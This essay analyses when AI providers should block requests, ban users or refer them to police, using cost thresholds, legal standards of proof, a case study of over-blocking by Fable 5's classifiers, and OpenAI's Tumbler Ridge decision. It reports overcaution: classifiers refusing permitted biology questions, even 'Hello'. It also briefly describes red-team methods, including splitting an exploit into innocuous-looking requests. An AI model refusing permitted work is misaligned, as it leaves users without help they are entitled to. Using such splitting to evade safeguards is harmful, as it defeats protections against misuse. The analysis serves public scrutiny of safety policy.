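Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. The provider should intervene when doing nothing costs more:

pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, as Blackstone's ratio suggests, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, a provider should block a request when the probability of harm is above 1%. At exactly 1%, the provider blocks 99 harmless requests for every harmful one, and the expected harm is the same whether it blocks or allows them. If a missed harm is a million times as bad as a wrongful block, which is not absurd when comparing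 a pandemic with a few wasted minutes, the threshold is about one in a million.

Mayson's break-even formula for detention divides the cost of restraint (C) by the cost of the harm (L), which gives 34%. With the same dollar figures, the rule here gives 25% because it leaves out the cost of detaining people who really would have attacked someone. Mayson is right to count that cost, since those people lose their liberty too. The two formulas give almost the same answer when L is much larger than C.

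Most interventions work only some of the time. If an intervention prevents a share e of harms, the benefit of intervening falls from pL to peL, and the threshold becomes C ÷ (C + eL).

| Share of harms prevented | Threshold if L = 99C | Threshold if L = 1,000,000C |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 2% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10% | 9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0% | Never intervene | Never intervene |

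The bottom row matters most in practice. It covers questions users can easily get answered elsewhere, such as the one about the rifle's range. No estimate of how terrible a shooting would be can justify refusing to answer them.

### Where the rule breaks down

If the loss is large enough, the rule justifies blocking nearly everyone. Take the earlier monitor that flagged about 10,000 of a million users, and suppose that L = 1,000,000C and that blocking always works. Under this rule, the provider should block everyone the monitor flagged. It should also block the 989,991 users the monitor cleared, because one of them is dangerous and a risk of about one in 990,000 is still above the threshold of about one in a million. The provider would therefore block the same people without the monitor.

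The rule also adds up the harm from errors without accounting for who is harmed. A thousand blocks spread across a million users count the same as a thousand blocks in one university department, although the department may have to stop work. Errors often affect some people more than others, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

Finally, the rule requires numbers that a provider can only guess. Nobody knows how much harm an AI-assisted pandemic would do, or how much a blocked question harms the person who asked it. If L is somewhere between 10,000C and 10,000,000C, the threshold is somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million, so a provider can defend almost any setting. Its estimate of p is also a guess, because it can't see what blocked users would have done.

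The rule is still worth keeping, mainly because critics can use it to infer from a provider's blocking decisions how it weighs missed harms against wrongful blocks. A provider that blocks requests it thinks have a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful is treating a missed harm as at least 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. That ratio may be right, but critics can dispute it once they know what it is.

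The worst result, blocking everyone, also depends on treating C, the harm from a wrongful block, as fixed. One blocked question about viruses wastes a few minutes, but blocking every biologist for a year could delay a vaccine and lead to deaths. Once a provider counts large losses on both sides, a possible catastrophe no longer automatically justifies blocking everyone.

### Milder interventions and verified access

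A provider can often reduce C instead of arguing about it. Suppose that a missed harm costs 1,000 units. Refusing a request costs a harmless user 10 units and prevents 90% of harms. Sending the request to a weaker model, a fallback, costs the user 1 unit and prevents 80%. (All these figures are invented.) The cheapest choice then depends on the risk:

| Estimated risk | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
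| Below about 0.12% | Answer normally |
| About 0.12% to 8% | Fallback |
| Above about 8% | Refuse |

If refusal were the only option, the provider would refuse everything above 1.1%. The fallback helps users whose risk is between 1.1% and 8%, because they get an answer instead of a refusal. But users between 0.12% and 1.1%, who would have got the best model, now get the weaker one. Milder interventions burden each person less but affect more people, so a provider that introduces one should expect more wrongful interventions in total.

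Another way to reduce wrongful blocks is verified access, in which the provider relaxes its restrictions for professionals who prove who they are. Suppose that 1,000 people ask how to grow a virus and one of them is dangerous, a risk of 0.1%. If 950 honest scientists get verified, 49 honest people and the dangerous one remain, and the risk among them is 2%. With L = 99C, blocking all 1,000 people would be unjustified, but blocking the remaining 50 is justified, and it wrongly blocks 49 people instead of 999.

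But those 49 are now worse off. They may be students, retired scientists or researchers at a small foreign laboratory, and their lack of paperwork now counts as evidence against them. Real programmes do favour institutions. OpenAI offers less restricted life sciences models to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Choosing who gets access also gives the company considerable power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which security teams can use the best tools, and therefore which teams gain a competitive advantage.

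Verification can also let dangerous people through, because it establishes who people are and not what they will do. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone in that position would probably have passed any check a provider could run. Verified users still need some monitoring, though it can be much lighter.

### Fable 5's safety margin

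Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this trade-off publicly in the summer of 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only Fable 5 has the full set of classifiers, which look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Another safeguard, against requests about building AI models, was hidden from users at first, but Anthropic agreed to make it visible after a day.

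Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers deliberately block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests. In terms of the cost rule, it lowered its threshold because it thought L had grown.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

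| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
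| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, patching | Allow, though some blocks happen by mistake |

The margin also buffers against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model's safeguards fail. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the probably harmless band, not the dangerous material beyond it. The simple cost rule leaves out this benefit because it is applied to each request separately, without accounting for what a successful jailbreak would lead to next.

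In biology, the margin covered nearly the whole subject. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research, and the models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy needs this skill, but someone designing a dangerous virus could also use it. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, prioritising releasing the model soon over making the classifier precise.

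### What "less than 5% of sessions" leaves out

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate includes both correct and mistaken interventions, and it averages over users with very different experiences. If 3% of sessions concerned biology, and the safeguards triggered in 95% of those but only 1.5% of the rest, the overall rate would be 4.3%. The company's figure would then be correct even though nearly every biologist was blocked.

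Outside tests suggest that something like this happened. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the long tasks in a set called Agents' Last Exam.

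*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an anonymous tester called seconds0, put 120 ordinary multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5 answered every question in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security, but none of the 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier also blocked 11 of 15 in virology. This was a small test of one version of the classifier, but 15 blocks out of 15 in biology are unlikely to be chance. The classifier should be less cautious as questions get further from anything dangerous, but on this evidence it wasn't, and it seems to have reacted to the topic instead.

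Some individual cases were even stranger. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though it no longer did when the article appeared. In *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that Fable 5 blocked "Hello." Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and remembered information from earlier chats. A disease modeller's saved material may therefore have triggered the block.

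Counting by session is also a poor measure for long jobs. If a classifier wrongly fires on one step in 1,000, it will interrupt a five-step chat 0.5% of the time and a 500-step agent task 39% of the time. Each interruption can also be worse for the agent. In seconds0's set-up, a block produced an error message instead of a weaker answer, and one such error could halt a larger job.

The best defence of the wide margin compares it with what users would have had otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus 100% of the time. Anthropic likewise says that a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

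That argument is persuasive for someone who asks about biology once a month but weaker for a biologist, who gained almost nothing from the release. It also does not show that the margin had to be as wide as it was.

### Three revisions

Anthropic widened the margin in its first revision. In June, the US government restricted the model because Amazon researchers had reported a way past its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more.

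The cost rule gives little support to this change. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one exploit demonstration in the report. Blocking Fable 5 from doing the same prevented almost no harm, so e was close to zero. Anthropic also described the technique as reaching only into the safety margin, which is meant to absorb such attacks. If a company treats every breach of the margin as a failure, it will need a second margin to protect the first. The new classifier probably made more sense as part of getting the whole model back to its users.

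The second revision, by contrast, reduced blocking. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained it on new examples. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists remained largely shut out of Fable 5.

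In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* defined the 85% more narrowly, as the fall in blocks on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. Total biology fallbacks may have fallen by less. The same announcement promised users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws that Fable 5 often could not. A provider can always reduce its false positives by deciding to allow more, which may be sensible but doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

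Verified access came more slowly. In June Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join a programme within weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations. A parallel Cyber Verification Program gave security professionals looser safeguards on weaker models. Both programmes have since grown, and vetted organisations can now use Claude Mythos 5.2 through them.

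### The missing half of the figures

Anthropic did not publish how many harmful biology requests its classifier missed before or after the August revision. It said only that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean 99.9% of the time or 90%.

Without this figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the revision was worthwhile. Suppose it lets through 850 requests a day that the old classifier would have stopped, L = 1,000,000C, and blocking always works. If one in 10 million of those requests is harmful, the revision avoids 850C a day in wrongful blocks and adds an expected loss of 85C. If one in 100,000 is harmful, the expected loss is 8,500C, ten times the amount avoided. Users would see the same 85% improvement in both cases. OpenAI's figures for its child abuse classifier were more informative, because OpenAI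 also reported that it still caught the same number of abusive images.

Misses in real traffic are hard to count, but a company can run the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful test requests and publish both miss rates. If a classifier catches all 1,000 requests in a realistic test set, its true miss rate on similar requests is probably below 0.3%. Publishing miss rates would not help attackers much, unlike publishing the exact requests that got through.

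Anthropic has done something close to this for cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers reached the maximum score on a test of how many harmful examples they flag. It also reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help reproduce known attacks. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of those they got a working exploit by combining the pieces with help from a weaker model. Anthropic does not count these as serious failures, because its policy allows each request and it expects weaker models could do as well on their own. But a test made up of openly harmful requests cannot measure how often splitting an attack this way works.

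Anthropic also did not report the number of blocked requests, the share of them that were harmless, or the size of the increase in wrongly flagged coding work. It deserves credit for being unusually open about having a safety margin, but its diagrams of the margin have no scale, so they don't show how many people fall inside it.

### Which mistakes get noticed

A provider feels a larger share of the harm from a missed attacker than from a wrongful block. A missed attacker can bring headlines, as Tumbler Ridge did for OpenAI, while a student whose question is wrongly blocked just tries a search engine. Suppose the harm from a missed attacker (L) is 99 times the harm from a wrongful block (C), so that the right threshold for blocking is a 1% probability of harm. If the provider feels all of L but only a twentieth of C, it will set its threshold at about 0.05% and block many requests that it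 should allow.

Wrongful blocks do real harm, but the harm is scattered and easy to overlook. mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, a newsletter on biodefence, describes failing to get Fable 5 to do anything remotely related to biology, including interpreting some laboratory measurements. A block like this does not make the news, even when the user works on defending against the threat the classifier is meant to stop. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before the model has written anything, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It says that false positives are rarest in the categories where it charges, but an honest user who is wrongly blocked in one of them still has to pay.

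Fable 5 also shows that wrongful blocks can become public when enough of them happen at once to people with an audience. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic also had a commercial reason to reduce wrongful blocks, because they affected paying customers, and it loosened the biology classifier within two months. Commercial pressure helps most when a large group shares a complaint. It helps a few hundred virologists much less, and hardly at all helps a user who never learns that a block was a mistake.

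For the worst harms, a provider can instead have an incentive to block too little. A company can lose no more than it has, while a pandemic could cause losses many times larger, so a provider that considers only its own losses will take too little care to prevent catastrophes. The same company could easily be too strict about embarrassing but limited harms and too lax about enormous ones. Telling customers how many blocks it has removed does nothing to correct the second error. Publishing the miss rate alongside the false positive rate every time a classifier changes would put some pressure on the company to correct both.

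## How much evidence each kind of intervention needs

A provider can set a threshold for its whole service by weighing wrongful blocks against missed harms. That threshold is less helpful to a reviewer who must decide whether a single conversation justifies a ban or a call to the police. Courts make such decisions using standards of proof, which get stricter as the consequences for the individual get worse.

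### From suspicion to proof

The Supreme Court compared three standards in *Addington*, from "more likely than not" up to "beyond a reasonable doubt". American police mostly use two lower standards.

Reasonable suspicion is enough to stop someone briefly. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop and looking in its window, about a dozen times in all. He suspected a planned robbery, stopped them and found guns. The Supreme Court approved the stop because the detective could point to "specific and articulable facts" rather than just a hunch.

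Arrests and most searches require probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the writer of an anonymous letter accused a couple of dealing drugs and predicted how they would travel to Florida for the next load. The Court thought the letter alone was not enough. But the police had confirmed much of the predicted journey, which gave them a "fair probability" of finding drugs. A provider's referral is a similar tip. It can give the police a reason to investigate, but they should normally confirm some of it themselves before they arrest anyone.

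Of these standards, only "more likely than not" corresponds to an obvious probability, anything above 50%. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), the federal judge Jack Weinstein reported a poll of the judges in his district. Among those willing to give figures, answers ranged from 60% to 75% for clear and convincing evidence, and from 76% to 95% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The Supreme Court has declined to put a number on probable cause. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it and arrested all three when none admitted owning it. The Court upheld the arrest and called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". It thought the men might well have been in business together. But if only one of them owned the drugs, the chance for each was one in three, so probable cause may not require that guilt be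 more likely than not.

Courts have good reasons to avoid percentages. Most evidence has no known frequency, and any frequency depends on the group chosen. A user who asks about rifles may be a teenager, a hunter and someone with a grudge, and each group has its own rate of violence. A percentage can also be high without any evidence about the individual. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. If the organiser sues a random spectator for the ticket price, there is a 50.1% chance that this person sneaked in. The organiser has apparently met the civil standard without any evidence against that person, and could win the same case against each of the 499 who paid.

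A provider can't avoid numbers altogether, because its monitor produces scores and the company has to decide what to do when a score reaches 0.8. Unlike judges, it also has thousands of similar past decisions to check. It can describe in words the facts a reviewer must find, then measure how often those findings are right.

### Matching the standard to the intervention

Courts developed these standards mainly for questions about the past and present, such as who owned the cocaine, so the standards fit predictions badly. Someone who has bought a rifle and named a victim may still be more likely to back out than to shoot. A provider that waited until an attack was more likely than not would refer almost nobody.

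The standards work better if the provider applies them to what the user has written, meant and done, and uses the cost rule for the risk that remains. If a reviewer is 90% sure that a shooting threat is sincere, and one in 20 people who sincerely make such threats carry them out, the risk of a shooting is about 4.5%. That risk would not meet any of the standards, but it is ample reason for the police to visit.

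On this approach, the requirements might look like this:

| Intervention | What the provider should establish | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious answers | Details on this subject could help someone do harm | No evidence about the user |
| Fallback or block | This request seeks such details | Reasonable suspicion |
| Suspension for a day or so | The user's own messages point towards harm | Reasonable suspicion |
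| Suspension for weeks | The user intends harm or has broken a serious rule | More likely than not |
| Permanent ban | The same | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Referral | The user has threatened serious violence or taken a step towards it, and seems to mean it | Probable cause |

OpenAI already does what the top row describes. According to Bot Mutiny, the company announced in October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It is also working to apply its stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent.

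For most interventions in the table, the evidence required rises with the damage a mistake would do, as in *Addington*. This also gives reviewers a reason to start with a mild intervention and see what the user does next.

Requiring more evidence for more severe interventions is open to objections. Under the cost rule, a large enough possible harm can justify drastic action on weak evidence. A low requirement for mild measures also lets a provider impose them on millions of people, as Anthropic did to biologists with Fable 5. The most practical objection is that if a ban needs much less evidence than a referral, reviewers with a worrying case will tend to choose the ban, because it lets them act without deciding whether the user is dangerous. The provider can then no longer monitor the user, and nobody else knows the user may need watching.

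That is why the table sets a lower standard for referral than for a permanent ban, although referral can do more harm. A ban settles the matter, at least until an appeal, while a referral passes it to people who can visit the user's home, check whether the user owns a gun and talk to the family. If providers had to prove their suspicions before calling the police, the police would hear only about cases that hardly needed investigating. The lower standard is defensible only if the provider sends the surrounding conversation and states its doubts. Otherwise the police may treat a tip as a finding, which is close to what the Brazilian farmer's lawyer says happened.

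### Probability, gravity, imminence and credibility

A referral threshold can depend on four factors. Probability is the chance that the harm will happen. Gravity is how bad it would be. Imminence is how soon it would happen. Credibility is how believable the evidence is, including whether the user is serious and able to do what they describe.

These invented cases show how the four come apart:

| What the user writes | Probability | Gravity | Imminence | Credibility |
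|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to punch Dave at lunch", after two earlier fights with Dave | High | Low | High | High |
| A plan to attack a school next spring, with photographs of a rifle and a floor plan | Moderate | Very high | Low | High |
| A promise to destroy parliament tonight with a home-made nuclear bomb | Almost nil | Extreme | High | Almost nil |
| A technical question about growing a virus | Very low | Extreme | Unknown | No threat to assess |

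A test that requires "imminent and credible" harm covers the case of Dave's colleague but may miss the school. To exclude the punch, it must also require that the harm be serious. OpenAI includes this requirement, escalating only cases that suggest serious harm.

Credibility differs from probability because a sincere person may still change their mind. It is also what reviewers can judge best, by looking for concrete preparation and for consistency from one evening to the next.

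A requirement that the harm be imminent is harder to defend, because an attack planned for next spring would kill as many people as one planned for tomorrow. The usual argument for it is that a later attack leaves time for gentler measures and for the person to reconsider. Short-range predictions are probably more reliable too. These are good reasons to wait while someone is still watching, but they are much weaker once the provider closes the account, because it may never get another chance to notice the plan. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, addresses a similar problem in self-defence. Its test is whether force is "immediately necessary", not whether the attack is imminent. A provider could likewise ask whether anyone will have a later opportunity to prevent the harm.

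### What OpenAI decided about the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June without telling the police.

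O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canadian ministers. The letter says an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken the usage policy and whether to refer it. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, from what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

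In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) recount that OpenAI's monitors flagged a user's conversations several times and that employees debated whether to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided the case fell short. OpenAI explained that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for instance if officers arrived unannounced at their door. Owen and Hayes think that concern is "not entirely unreasonable" but that a company should not resolve it alone. They also oppose relying on mandatory reporting, because it would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a large scale and would take effect only once harm was close. They want a regulator to set public conditions for these decisions.

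After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return did not catch her. According to O'Leary, the company found the second account only after she was publicly named as the shooter, and then gave it to the police.

OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria to allow for users who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if they never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

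Some of this change apparently came before the shooting. In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with experts "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force by the winter, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence, and this account might have been reviewed again. Rechecking old borderline cases whenever the criteria change would take fairly little time, because reviewers have already read them once.

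The new wording is better because it no longer requires a time and place, which few people planning a murder give a chatbot. But it still refers to imminent violence, and the shooting came eight months after the ban. Even a reviewer who knew in June 2025 exactly when the attack would happen could have truthfully said it was not imminent. "Potential risk" is also so broad that it could describe almost anyone who is furious and owns a knife, so the threshold depends on how reviewers apply the phrase.

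### The lawsuits

Sharma (2026) counts 38 Tumbler Ridge cases against OpenAI in the federal court in San Francisco in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Seven families sued in April. Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September, and British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. The mother of Maya Gebala, a badly injured 12-year-old, had also sued in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*.

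The plaintiffs' central allegation, as reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), is that OpenAI's investigations team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the account. They say the company's systems flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning" and the team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people". The September plaintiffs also allege that the company's public relations side, under global affairs chief Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision and denied that public relations or politics played any role.

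No court has tested these allegations. If the plaintiffs are right about the recommendation, OpenAI's trained reviewers thought the evidence was good enough and someone above them disagreed. The problem would then be who makes the decision, and lowering the written threshold would not necessarily fix it.

British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. Sharma notes that the province's eight claims match the first eight in one of the families' complaints word for word. One is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. Another is negligent entrustment, which can make someone liable for lending a car to a known drunk. The province's theory is that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a person it had already banned for violent misuse. The province also alleges that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting. That claim requires proof of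 what the company actually knew and is probably much harder to establish.

OpenAI has not yet answered the substance of the claims. In September it asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province's attorney general replied that OpenAI decided in California not to report the account (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). British Columbia's premier accuses OpenAI of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

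In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all of the shooter's chat logs and ordered their release on 8 December, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives. She found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons to keep them secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

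In the ruling, Corley described Van Rootselaar as someone who had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health. She therefore belonged to the group that OpenAI says it was trying to protect from unannounced police visits. Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act generally bars the companies it covers from disclosing users' messages, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. A company that thinks the Act applies has a legal reason to require imminent danger before making a referral. It loses that reason if the Act does not apply, but one ruling about sealing documents is a weak basis for changing a policy.

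### Does one missed case show that the threshold was wrong?

Even if OpenAI should have referred the account in the Tumbler Ridge case, it does not follow that the company should refer more accounts like it. The account became public because its owner killed eight people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and belonged to people who have hurt no one.

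Suppose OpenAI lowers its threshold. The result depends on how many people it refers for each one who would have attacked, and on how often a police visit stops the attack:

| People referred per future attacker | Visits per attack prevented, if police stop half | Visits per attack prevented, if police stop a tenth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |

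Suppose also that each visit takes six hours of police time and that one in 10,000 ends with somebody dead or badly hurt. (These figures, like those in the table, are invented.) If it takes 10,000 visits to prevent one attack, the police spend 60,000 hours on them, about a year's work for 35 officers, and one person is killed or badly hurt. Most people would accept that to prevent a shooting that killed eight and injured about 25. If it takes a million visits, 100 people are killed or badly hurt to prevent the same shooting.

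A police visit can endanger the person it is meant to protect. In June 2020 a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot dead 26-year-old Chantel Moore after someone had asked the police to check that she was safe. A visit can also do harm that is harder to see. A teenager who told a chatbot about violent thoughts and then met two officers at the door may not confide in anyone again. If many users learn that what they write can bring the police, the people whom providers most want to notice will write less.

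The little evidence available suggests that OpenAI's current test is far from the bottom of the table. The company makes more than 200 referrals a quarter, or roughly 800 a year. If one of those 800 people would otherwise have carried out a mass shooting, and the police stop half of such attacks, it takes about 1,600 visits to prevent one attack. Preventing an attack looks well worth that many visits. But perhaps none of the 800 would have attacked anyone, and some of the referrals may concern other dangers.

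OpenAI is best placed to answer the question. It could apply its current criteria to every account it banned for violence in 2025 and publish how many it would now refer. If it would refer only 50, the old threshold was indefensible, but if it would refer 50,000, the company's worry about over-enforcement was reasonable, even though it got this case terribly wrong.

### The case from the victims' side

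The families can object that this reasoning starts from the wrong group. A monitor had flagged Van Rootselaar, people had read her messages, and the company had thought them serious enough for a ban. If the allegation about the investigators is true, her case should be compared with accounts that trained staff wanted to refer and managers did not. There may have been only a handful of those in a year, and referring all of them would have had almost no downside.

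The two kinds of mistake also affect people in very different positions. A harmless user who gets a police visit can explain, but the children at the school could not protect themselves from a danger that OpenAI had assessed in private. The company earned money from the service that created the information, while other people bore the risk of its not sharing it. Tim Marple, who once worked on OpenAI's investigations team, similarly complained to Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who profit from them.

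OpenAI also did not need to be sure that she was dangerous. British Columbia argues in its complaint, as quoted by Weichel, that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". On this view, OpenAI only had to decide whether someone should investigate, but it confused that with deciding whether she was dangerous, which it was badly placed to do.

This is a strong case for referring that account and others like it, but a weaker one for a general duty to report every flag, which would make the few serious cases hard to find among thousands of trivial ones. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Edelson PC (2026) also go too far when they summarise the complaints as alleging that OpenAI "knew about the shooting eight months in advance". Even if the staff recommended a referral, they knew only about a threat, because the shooting had not yet happened.

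The Government of British Columbia also wants Canada-wide standards for all AI companies, with clear thresholds for reporting credible risks, which is a more modest request than liability. If the standards were public, victims could show that a company had broken them, and users would know roughly what could get them reported to the police.

### Is a provider like a therapist?

British Columbia bases its failure-to-warn claim on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom he did not name but who was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar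 killed her.

In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), California's Supreme Court held that the parents of a woman killed by a patient could sue his therapists. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use "reasonable care to protect the intended victim". This duty overrides confidentiality because "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

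*Tarasoff* resembles the OpenAI case because in both, someone confided violent thoughts, a professional took them seriously, and nobody told the people in danger. But somebody did call the police in *Tarasoff*, which makes it harder to argue that a telephone call would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia will have to show that the RCMP would probably have done more than the campus police did.

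The analogy is also imperfect. A therapist's duty arises from a special relationship with a patient, whom the therapist knows, meets repeatedly and can ask what they mean. OpenAI's reviewers see text from a stranger, one of hundreds of millions of users. They do have an exact record of every word, which most therapists lack, and ChatGPT could ask a follow-up question, which narrows the gap. Scale is the more serious difference. A duty that covers what a therapist "should" have noticed applies to a few dozen patients, but for a provider it could cover every conversation that the monitor missed. A court could avoid this by limiting the duty to cases that a human reviewer has judged dangerous, but a company could then escape the duty by reviewing less, unless the law also required reasonable review.

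The plaintiffs' case may also depend on whether the victims were identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood and then killed one. California later passed a statute limiting therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. If Van Rootselaar named the school, its pupils might count as identifiable. If she wrote only about shooting people, *Thompson* is a real obstacle for the plaintiffs. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has already argued in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The first argument is harder to make about Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI's staff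 had read and banned her account.

A duty to warn can also backfire. Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists would commit too many of them to hospital. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states with different versions of the rule and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. The estimate is far from conclusive, because states that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason to doubt that more warnings always lead to fewer deaths.

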